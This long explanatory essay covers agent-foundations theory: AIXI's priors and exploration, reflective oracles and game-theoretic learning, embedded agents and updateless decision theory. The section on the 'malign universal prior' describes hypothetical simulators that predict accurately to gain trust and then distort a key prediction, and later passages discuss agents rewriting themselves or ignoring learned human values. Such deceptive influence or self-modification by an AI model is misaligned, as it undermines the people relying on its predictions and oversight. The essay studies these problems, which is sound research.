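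A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, doesn't use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too, in the class of all computable environments. To beat a policy π in this sense, a rival must respond differently to some history. One environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π would do and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to store only a finite history and one action. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't beat π.

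Every policy is Pareto optimal, but most predictors are not. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that the universal mixture is Pareto optimal as a predictor, and that for some measures of error every other predictor does worse in at least one environment.

### Choosing the machine by its naturalness or from axioms

An obvious objection is that nobody would build an agent on such a contrived machine. Commenters under *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggest that any ordinary programming language, such as C++, would probably work, though one of them calls this an instinct rather than a proof.

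Attempts to define what makes a machine natural have made little progress. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who considered how probable it is that one universal machine, fed with random bits, will imitate another. One could keep moving from machine to machine with these probabilities and weight each machine by the share of time spent on it, but Müller found that these shares never settle down.

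Another idea is to accept only machines that need short interpreters to and from some standard machine. The standard machine must still be chosen, and the rule does not exclude the lever example. The interpreter in one direction takes about seven bits. The length of the other depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the standard machine, ε and π, and here π is "always pull left", which has a very short description. A limit on interpreter length therefore excludes elaborate dogmas but not simple ones.

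Sunehag and Hutter try to derive the prior from demands on an agent's behaviour. They ask the agent to predict by choosing a program, and they state four principles:

1. Computability: the agent's guess about the future must be the output of a program.
2. Rationality: its choices among bets must be consistent. For instance, it must accept the sum of any two bets that it would accept separately. Together with a few similar conditions, this implies that the agent acts as if it had probabilities.
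3. Indifference: its first choice between programs depends only on their lengths and the rewards at stake.
4. Time consistency: an observation that agrees with the chosen program's output gives the agent no reason to change its choice. This implies conditionalising.

Together these principles lead to Solomonoff's prior. Sunehag and Hutter extend them to AIXI by replacing computable sequences with computable environments. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that, in a very loose sense, Solomonoff's method follows from rationality.

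The derivation explains why an agent would use weights of the form 2⁻ⁿ. But the third principle refers to lengths on a given reference machine, as Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge. The weights therefore depend on the choice of machine, just as indifference gave 1/2 or 1/3 for the box with the carrot depending on the code. An agent whose reference machine is the dogmatic one satisfies all four principles and still never pulls the right lever.

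### Making the agent explore

If the problem is that the agent never tests its beliefs, one possible fix is to make it explore. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore, which adds periods of deliberate exploration to the usual calculation. Its average performance over time approaches that of the best possible policy in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses.

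In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that no agent can meet a stronger version of this standard, which requires the agent's performance, not just its average performance, to approach the optimum. They also show that whether an agent can meet even the weaker version depends on how it discounts future rewards.

The weaker guarantee also allows disasters, because it compares the agent only with the best policy available from the agent's current situation. An agent that falls into a trap where its actions no longer affect its reward therefore counts as optimal from then on. To meet the guarantee, BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

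A commenter under *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* proposes a protected learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try actions it would otherwise avoid. This would work in the lever example, because one forced pull of the right lever yields 1 and rules out ν. The commenter argues that all universal priors should converge if the phase is long enough, although a ridiculous prior would take an extremely long time.

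Another commenter asks how the operator would know when to end the learning phase. Suppose the agent's prior gives a large weight to an environment exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. No training session can test that. An agent with a good prior will explore sensibly without being forced to, while some of the errors in a bad prior will be about actions that no operator would dare to try. The learning phase would then help only with a prior somewhere in between, and the commenter knows of no proposal for one. The first commenter answers that even an agent with a perfect prior could only approximate it, and would need the learning phase to correct the approximation.

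Suppose two physical theories fit all the data, and an experiment would distinguish them but would destroy the universe if the first is true. Whether the agent should run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, so it seems that no fixed amount of exploration is right for every prior. A learning phase can remove errors the designer has thought to look for, but the designer still needs a good prior for everything too dangerous to try.

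### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

These difficulties all concern action, but in 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior may be dangerous even for prediction. Christiano called the prior "malign", and the claim has been disputed since, as nostalgebraist recounts in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Xu's post states the claim most fully.

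Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a certain person will type next. One program simulates our universe from its beginning and picks out that person's keyboard. The laws of physics may be short, but the instructions for finding one keyboard are long. Another program simulates a different, simpler universe, in which intelligent beings evolve and, for their own reasons, simulate ours. It outputs whatever those beings write in some conspicuous place. This second program may be shorter because it leaves the work of finding the keyboard to them.

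The beings might want to do this because their universe is one of the programs in the prior. If they work that out, they can influence anyone who relies on the prior. They would predict accurately until their program had gained weight, and then distort a prediction that an important decision depended on. Xu argues that the cheating doesn't make the program longer, because nobody has to write it in. The beings arrive at the plan by themselves.

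Xu estimates the lengths involved. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world in which complex patterns develop, in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. A starting pattern and a rule for reading off the output bring the total to perhaps 16 bytes, and Xu allows 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with intelligent life. By comparison, he thinks the observations of someone about to make an important decision with the universal prior would contain at least a million bytes of information.

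The choice of reference machine matters here too, because the beings can concentrate on users whose machine makes the beings' universe a short program and ignore the rest. Xu estimates that between one user in a million and one in a billion fits this description, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to target. Multiplied together, these fractions are worth 30 to 40 bits of program length. Xu says the figures are guesses, and the conclusion that such beings would control a substantial part of the prior depends on them.

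The main objection, raised in the exchange under *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the beings would have to understand the prior without being able to use it. They live inside a computable program with limited resources, and they are trying to predict the decisions of someone who has access to a sum over all programs. The objection holds that the argument works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. A reply in the same exchange is that such differences are common, because some algorithms solve a problem far more efficiently than others, and the beings need only be more efficient than the method that is running them.

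That reply shows that a gap is possible, but the beings need more than an efficient way to predict bits. They must work out who is using the prior, on which machine, and where in their own universe the output will be read. Wyeth's post adds that their universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, and that its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to run many simulations. They may also have to coordinate with rivals in other universes, which is hard if none of them can compute the universal prior. Even then, Wyeth thinks, the hypothesis loses weight each time a crucial moment passes and nobody interferes. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. That seems more likely than the alternative, although nobody has calculated the weights on either side.

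Wyeth had earlier dismissed the argument entirely, on the grounds that if the prior gives serious weight to simulators, perhaps we should too. He changed his mind because Solomonoff's prior does not include the assumption that the predictor runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, the data could as easily come from the interior of a star as from a camera on a robot, so the true hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot. The simulators' hypothesis can do without most of those bits, because simulators would only be interested in places where someone makes decisions. A reviewer commenting on Xu's post traces the problem to the same source and concludes that it would affect any sufficiently powerful agent that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own inputs. Penalising slow programs, or replacing Solomonoff's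 weights with others, would not remove the problem.

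## Agents whose prior includes agents like themselves

Because AIXI is not computable, the universal prior leaves out every world that contains one. When two AIXIs play a game against each other, neither has its real environment in its prior. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not guarantee in this case that either agent will learn to predict the other.

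Other Bayesian agents have the same gap. An agent that averages over a class of environments and then picks the best action does more computation than the environments do. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. This can't be true of an agent whose prior covers other agents like itself.

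### Kalai and Lehrer's repeated games

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the problem in 1993 for players who play the same game together repeatedly. Each player knows her own payoffs, sees every move, starts with a prior over the others' strategies, and always plays what is best given her current beliefs. Her prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

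Their example was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. The players consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", where t can also be infinite. A patient player who is sure that her opponent will defect from round 10 does best to defect from round 9, because she gets 3 instead of 2 in that round and loses nothing later. Her best reply is therefore also one of these strategies, and this holds whatever weights she gives them. Both players' priors therefore contain a grain of truth, and the players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

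Leike and colleagues note that adding Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, to the list of strategies can leave a player's best reply off the list. A player who has defected against someone who may be playing Tit for Tat can gain by offering to cooperate again, but no strategy on the original list ever returns to cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing reply may start a process that never ends. Once player 2's prior includes player 1's new strategy, player 2's own best strategy may change to one that player 1's prior leaves out. Adding that strategy to player 1's prior can change player 1's best strategy, and so on. The list of strategies has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best replies to beliefs about the list. It can't contain every conceivable strategy, because there are uncountably many and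 a prior can give positive probability to only countably many. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class of strategies that works.

### Reflective oracles

The solution gives every program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The best-known one, the halting oracle, determines whether a given program ever stops. It can't do this for programs that consult the halting oracle. That requires a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation with programs that consult it. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

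A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above p, and no if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p. If neither condition holds, because the probability of a 1 is exactly p or because the program may never finish, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

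The oracle must be able to answer at random because a program can query it about the program's own output. Suppose a program queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, then 1 − q is above 1/2, so the oracle should always answer yes, which contradicts q being below 1/2. If q is above 1/2, the oracle should always answer no, which is also a contradiction. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that threshold the oracle may answer at random.

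The proof that a reflective oracle exists covers all questions at once. Any assignment of answer probabilities to the questions determines how every program behaves, and the programs' behaviour determines which answers the rules allow. A reflective oracle is an assignment that the rules allow given the behaviour it produces, so it is a fixed point. If the oracle could only say yes or no, the allowed answer would jump from one to the other at the threshold, and there might be no fixed point. Letting the oracle answer randomly at the threshold allows every probability in between, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees a consistent assignment. The same kind of argument proves that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

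### Matching pennies

Suppose Ann and Bob each write a program that shows heads or tails. Ann wins if the two match; otherwise Bob wins. If each program tried to simulate the other, neither would finish. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley expects him to think.

With a reflective oracle, each program needs only one query. Ann's program queries whether Bob's shows heads with probability above 1/2, then shows heads if the oracle returns yes and tails if it returns no. Bob's program makes the same query about Ann's, but shows tails on yes and heads on no. Let a be the probability that the oracle returns yes to Ann's program, and b the probability that it returns yes to Bob's. Ann's program then shows heads with probability a, and Bob's with probability 1 − b.

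| Suppose a is | Ann shows heads | Then b must be | Bob shows heads | Then a must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1/2 | more than half the time | 1 | never | 0 |
| below 1/2 | less than half the time | 0 | always | 1 |

Both rows lead to a contradiction, so a is 1/2. By the same reasoning b is 1/2, and both players show heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although neither program contains an instruction to randomise.

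The oracle may answer yes and no with unequal probabilities. Suppose Ann wins 1 for matching on heads but only 1/2 for matching on tails. She should then show heads if Bob does so with probability above 1/3, so her program queries the oracle about that threshold instead. The only consistent oracle answers yes to Ann's program half the time and to Bob's two thirds of the time. Bob therefore shows heads one third of the time, which is again his equilibrium strategy.

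### A class that contains its own Bayesian agents

Leike and colleagues apply this to AIXI. Their class of reflective environments consists of every program that can consult a given reflective oracle. If a program might fail to produce an output, the oracle's answers fill in the missing probability. The agent's prior gives every environment in the class some weight, for example based on the length of its program.

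They prove that the resulting mixture is itself in the class, so the agent's beliefs are no harder to compute than the worlds they are about. They also prove that for every environment in the class, the oracle makes some optimal policy computable. An ordinary program could calculate the values V₁ and V₂ of two actions ever more precisely without finding out whether they are equal. With the oracle, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If the values differ, the answer identifies the better action. If they are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are optimal.

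The class therefore contains the Bayesian agents that reason about it. Each agent's hypotheses include a world with several such agents, so each agent's prior has a grain of truth.

Earlier theorems had suggested that this was impossible. John Nachbar proved that, in a broad range of repeated games, no class of strategies can have four properties at once:

1. Players learn to predict each other.
2. The class allows simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions.
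3. For every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic one that only takes actions the first strategy takes with at least some fixed probability.
4. Every player always has a nearly optimal reply in the class.

Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class lacks the third property. They number all the programs and define a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle what program t would do, then does the opposite. Each deterministic program in the class therefore takes an action this strategy would never take in at least one round.

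Dean Foster and Peyton Young had a different objection. A rational player randomises only if two actions have exactly equal value. If the payoffs in matching pennies are changed by small random real numbers, exact ties have probability zero. The players then don't randomise, so either they fail to predict each other or one of them misses a chance to exploit the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued payoffs, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the values tie exactly. This answers the objection, but by excluding almost all the payoffs Foster and Young had in mind.

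### Learning to play an unknown game

If the players know the game, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem should now apply. Leike and colleagues said in a 2016 paper that it did, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, write that it did not fully prove this. They supply the proof for repeated games with computable payoffs.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues imagine matching pennies between one player who repeats heads, heads, tails and another who always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, though the second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. Leike and colleagues prove that under some dogmatic priors, like the one that kept AIXI at the left-hand lever, both players repeat their original patterns forever. Each prior gives the true environment positive probability, but each player expects disaster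 if she does anything else.

The positive result replaces Bayes-optimal play with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. In the lever example, the dogmatic prior gave the punishing environment a probability of 0.990, so the agent would pick some other environment about one time in a hundred. If the right-hand lever is best in that environment, the agent pulls it and finds that no punishment follows. When all the players use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, the probability that each of them is playing within ε of a best reply tends to one, for every ε above zero and every computable game.

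However, these agents sometimes act against their own estimates. The Thompson sampler sometimes pulls the right-hand lever even though its estimates favour the left, and if the punishing environment were real, it would end up being punished. The equilibrium is also weaker than usual, because the players need not have learned what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

Wyeth and colleagues require the prior's weights to add up to one, because otherwise an agent using Thompson sampling might fail to pick any environment. The usual universal weights can add up to less than one, and a program can only approximate them from below. For a Bayesian mixture, the oracle can fill in what is missing, but Wyeth and colleagues don't know how to use it to correct the individual weights so that they sum to one.

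### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one. At stage k, their algorithm assigns answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the answers break the rules. If they don't, it refines them and adds another question. If no refinement works, it returns to an earlier stage and tries different answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the answers chosen at any given stage eventually stop changing, and the answers converge to a reflective oracle.

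This property is called limit computability, and the agents in the convergence theorem also have it. One can stop the calculation at any time and use the current answer, but there is no general way to tell how close it is to the correct one. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to oracles for agents with more than two actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) regard limit computability as the main reason to take the reflective version of AIXI seriously, since nobody has shown that AIXI itself is limit-computable without allowing slightly suboptimal choices.

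### Predicting one's own actions

The agents described so far have priors over other agents but still treat their own actions as inputs from outside the world. The most direct way to change this is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, with actions and percepts in a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They say researchers usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

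They prove that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI takes the actions as given and always learns this rule. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on the right answer, and the probability it gives to the percepts so far, given the actions, falls to zero.

The proof relies on an adversarially chosen, incomputable sequence of actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself, so the theorem does not show that the agent would behave badly. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to one partly fixes the failure, because the predictor then learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it sees. So in the copying example, the missing probability had gone to programs that stop printing, not to the wrong percept.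 It is an open problem whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance. None of these theorems addresses the other common complaint about AIXI, that it can't represent the possibility of something in the world overwriting its program.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps one prior over environments and a separate one over its own policy. It looks one step ahead and assumes it will then act as it predicts. Its behaviour converges to AIXI's only if its actual policy is among those it considers, and Catt and colleagues didn't construct a class of policies that meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle, but did not check another technical condition of the convergence proof.

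### A prior over universes

Meulemans and colleagues go further and use a single prior over what they call universes, each of which specifies both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its percepts, so an action can be evidence about the rest of the world. For example, if other agents run similar programs, what the agent does is a clue to what they will do.

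Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. It gives probability 0.45 to universes where both players cooperate, 0.45 to those where both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed cases. If it cooperates, the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

| Action | Probability that the other cooperates, given the action | Expected payoff | Expected payoff if the action is no evidence |
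|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Defect | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2 |

The agent cooperates if it treats its action as evidence of what its opponent will do, and defects otherwise. Cooperating is better in this game if the players act alike with probability above 3/4. That probability is 1 in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the agent has proof that its opponent is an exact copy.

This result depends on the decision rule as well as the prior. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as the agent does in the third column. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, so it recommends defecting even with the same prior. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities. These are reasons to study the rule,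 but they would not persuade a causal decision theorist that it is correct.

Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a universal prior favours similarity without being designed to, because the program for a universe with two copies of an agent needs to contain the agent's code only once. They prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. The maximum entropy prior, by contrast, made an agent's choice independent of its copy's unless a constraint connected them.

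But the theorem guarantees only some connection, which could be much weaker than the game requires. If an agent's code takes 1,000 bits, specifying a particular different agent takes about 1,000 more, but there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such agents, so their combined weight needn't be small. The weight of exact copies depends on how many bits it takes to write "the same again" on the reference machine. In a single game with a stranger, the agent gets no data that could correct for the choice of machine.

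Conditioning on one's own actions also raises the 0/0 problem described at the start of the discussion of embedded agents. Meulemans and colleagues require the prior to give every history and action positive probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. Including a universe where everything happens at random meets this requirement. The calculation is then possible, but its result may not be sensible. If the agent is almost certain that it won't take some action, its forecast of what would follow may come mainly from universes where it acts at random, and these may be poor guides to the real one.

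For such an agent, having a grain of truth means that its prior gives positive probability to the universe that contains the agent. That universe partly depends on the prior, because different weights would lead the agent to act differently. Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways to build a prior that includes this universe. One extends the reflective oracle. The other uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor. They prove that such an inductor exists.

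Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, these agents learn to predict both themselves and each other. Their play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent does what is best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. The agents reach an equilibrium that reflects the true similarities only under further conditions.

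### What the reflective prior assumes

These results solve the problem Kalai and Lehrer posed, because they describe large classes in which every agent gives the truth positive probability. But the agents' priors also contain facts that nobody learned, and some of these facts come from the oracle. Suppose Ann and Bob both win if their coins match, and each uses a program that queries the oracle about the other's program and copies the answer. An oracle that makes both show heads is consistent, and so is one that makes both show tails. Whichever oracle they share, they agree from the first round without any evidence about each other. If Ann used the first oracle and Bob the second, she would show heads, he would show tails, and both would lose.

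Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They also note that for any probability distribution, some reflective oracle makes it computable. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't fix its answers about certain programs that never finish, so those answers could encode arbitrary facts about the world. Choosing an oracle is therefore an assumption, like choosing a reference machine. Requiring the oracle to be limit-computable narrows the choice but does not determine it.

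The prior's weights are also still arbitrary. A grain of truth can be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the dogmatic priors in matching pennies show that it may do little to help an agent that has to act.

The agent is still far too large to fit inside its own world, as Emmy, the embedded agent, must. It averages over infinitely many programs, and its oracle settles every question about a calculation that finishes, so like AIXI it is never uncertain about the trillionth digit of pi. Wyeth and Hutter call the lack of any limit on computation a serious weakness, and say it is unclear how such an agent would think about improving itself. A physical agent could run the approximation algorithm for only a limited time, and the theorems don't guarantee how good its predictions would be when it stopped.

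## Updateless decision theory and the choice of its prior

All the agents described so far conditionalise on what they observe, so evidence can correct at least some of the errors in their priors. An updateless agent gives up that correction. The programmer Wei Dai proposed the theory behind such agents in 2009, and it became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). It appeals because it removes a weakness of agents that update.

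### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the weakness. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent had no warning and will never meet Omega again.

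An agent that conditionalises refuses. It knows that the coin landed tails, so paying costs $100 and brings nothing. But before the toss, the same agent would have preferred to be one that pays, because a policy of paying has an expected gain of

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

and a policy of refusing has an expected gain of 0. If someone had offered the day before to rewrite the agent so that it would pay, it would have accepted. Supporters of updatelessness regard this as the main argument for it, since an updateless agent already has the policy that the other agent would want to switch to.

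Some versions of the problem favour the updateless agent whatever its prior. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while one that always refuses gets nothing.

Abram Demski points out in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) that in Nesov's version, the gain from paying goes only to another possible self, one that the paying agent no longer believes is real. The claim that paying has a higher expected value therefore depends entirely on the prior.

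### Dai's rule

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai treats the agent as a program and each possible world as a larger program that may run the agent somewhere inside it. Each world has a weight. When the agent receives an input, it considers every output it could give, works out how all the worlds would unfold if it gave that output to that input, and picks the one with the highest weighted total of utility. It never sets the weight of a world to zero. In a follow-up in February 2010, Dai had the agent choose a complete policy at once:

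π* = argmax over π of Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over the possible worlds w

Here P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent's policy is π.

AIXI's rule looks almost the same, but AIXI's reward in an environment depends only on what it does there, while U(w, π) can also depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise in w. For example, in the world where the coin lands heads, Omega pays according to what the agent would have done if it had landed tails.

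Without such connections, an updateless agent behaves as if it conditionalised. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red and is scored for accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those that remain, as conditionalising recommends. In general, if the payoff after each observation depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the expected payoff is a sum with a separate part for each observation, and the agent maximises each part separately. Conditionalising only divides each part by the probability of its observation, which doesn't change which action is best.

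### Where the one half comes from

Omega tells the agent that the coin landed tails, but the calculation still uses a probability of 1/2 for heads, which somebody had to choose. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* notes that theorists infer a sensible prior from the story before they apply the theory, and argues that this step deserves much more study than it gets.

The 1/2 can only describe what the agent would have believed at some earlier time, not the physics of the coin, because Nesov asks the reader to assume that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse. If the agent's prior probability of heads was h, a policy of paying has an expected value of 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive only when h is above 1/101. An agent that started out 99.5% sure of tails should therefore refuse, even though it follows the same rule as the agent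 that started at 1/2 and should pay.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) makes the difficulty worse by replacing the coin with a marble in an urn. Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red, provided that the agent would have given up 1,000 if it were blue. The marble turns out to be blue. Because the stakes are equal, the agent should pay only if its prior probability of red was above 1/2. Suppose the agent has studied this marble for years, and thought red 60% likely at the age of twenty and 40% likely at thirty. It should pay if its prior is the opinion it held at twenty, but not if it is the one it held at thirty. There may also have been a prediction market on the marble's colour that the agent never heard of, whose price could also serve as the prior.

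A natural answer is to use everything the agent knows except what Omega has just revealed. But the agent may have no clear idea what it would believe without that knowledge. One commenter compares the difficulty to hindsight bias in legal practice. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* asks how far back the agent should go, and whether going back to the initial conditions of the universe would change the answer.

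### Lizard World

Even if everyone agrees that the coin has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, the verdict assumes that nothing else in the prior affects the decision. Demski questions this assumption with an example called Lizard World. Its inhabitants admire agents that update, and they reward anyone whose policy matches what an updating agent would do on Earth. Like Omega, they can work out what an agent would do somewhere it isn't.

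Suppose the agent's prior gives probability q to Lizard World and 1 − q to an Earth where Omega makes its offer, and that the lizards pay R to an agent whose policy is to refuse Omega. Paying Omega has an expected value of (1 − q) × 4,950, and refusing has an expected value of q × R. The agent therefore refuses when

q × R > (1 − q) × 4,950

If q is 1/2, a reward R above 4,950 is enough. If q is one in a million, R has to be above about 4.95 billion. A broad prior such as Solomonoff's includes many strange worlds, and some of them may offer rewards that large. Capping utility below 4.95 billion would stop a one-in-a-million world from determining the agent's choice, but a more probable world still could.

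An updating agent would also refuse Omega, but only because it has learned that the coin landed tails. The benefit of updating is clearer if the lizards instead reward agents who never carry an umbrella on Earth. An updating agent sees people rather than lizards, gives Lizard World a probability of zero, and takes an umbrella when it rains. An updateless agent sees the same people, but if q × R is large enough, it never takes an umbrella. It makes the relevant observation every day without changing its behavior, whereas AIXI with the dogmatic prior never made the observation that would have corrected it.

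A commenter on Nesov's post described a similar case in 2009, in which "No-mega" gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With these amounts, the agent should refuse Omega if the probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is above about 33%. Another commenter objected that No-mega hardly matters once Omega has appeared. But an updateless agent doesn't change its weights when Omega appears, and the commenter who worked out the threshold later accepted that No-mega matters even in worlds where only Omega appears.

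### Nosy neighbours

The same thing can happen with an agent that is supposed to learn what people value. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) describes designers who think it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows, and have ruled out everything else. Their updateless machine can find out which is correct within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the one people don't value is worth nothing.

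The results depend on whether each set of values applies only to the world in which it is correct. A nosy neighbour is a hypothesis under which what happens in other possible worlds also matters. In the right-hand column of the table, if people value puppies, then puppies made in rainbow world count as much as puppies made in puppy world, and likewise for rainbows.

| Policy | Expected value, ordinary hypotheses | Expected value, nosy neighbours |
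|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |

With ordinary hypotheses in its prior, the updateless agent learns what people value and makes it. But if the prior contains nosy neighbours, the agent makes rainbows in both worlds. If people value puppies, it learns this in three seconds but still makes no puppies.

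Demski argues that a utility function can count puppies in a world that doesn't exist, because one world can contain facts about another. For example, someone in puppy world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow world, and a nosy utility function could count what happens in the simulation. Mathematics alone may be enough, since it presumably contains a description of both worlds. It isn't safe to give every hypothesis with a nosy utility function a probability of zero, because real human values may be nosy. Someone who would be sorry to learn of suffering in a purely mathematical universe has such values.

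### Two conditions for learning

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes two ways to state what has gone wrong. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the result of conditionalising P₀ on everything the agent has observed up to step n.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases without bound.

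Learning-UDT also applies to n = 0, so the agent must eventually do what its original prior recommends. It must also eventually do what P₁, P₂ and all later distributions recommend, which is possible only if these recommendations eventually agree.

Demski gives a case where the best policy under P₀ and the best policy under the updated distribution never agree. Omega returns every week and makes the same offer about the same coin toss. Under P₀, each payment is worth 4,950 on average, so the best policy is to pay forever. Once the agent has seen tails, the best policy under the updated distribution is never to pay again. No sequence of decisions can follow both policies, so Learning-UDT rules out any prior that produces this situation.

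Eventual Learning allows the agent to change its mind slowly. If f(t) = t/2, for example, the agent acts on the beliefs it would have had at half its present age. If the coin lands tails in week 10, the agent pays up to week 19 and refuses from week 20. If Omega makes an offer about a fresh coin in week 1,000, the agent uses its beliefs from week 500, which don't settle how the coin landed, and pays. By then it has long since stopped listening to the lizards. But the condition doesn't fix the rate of learning, and if f(t) = t, the agent conditionalises at once and never pays.

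Eventual Learning gives an agent a reason to rewrite itself, a problem UDT was supposed to avoid. In week 9 the agent can predict that it will stop paying in week 20 if the coin lands tails, which is a loss by its week 9 beliefs. Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would keep its own rule either. He expects one with a broad prior to change itself for the worse or to notice its learning problem and try to fix it. This reply weakens the case for UDT, but it doesn't remove the agent's reason to rewrite itself in week 9.

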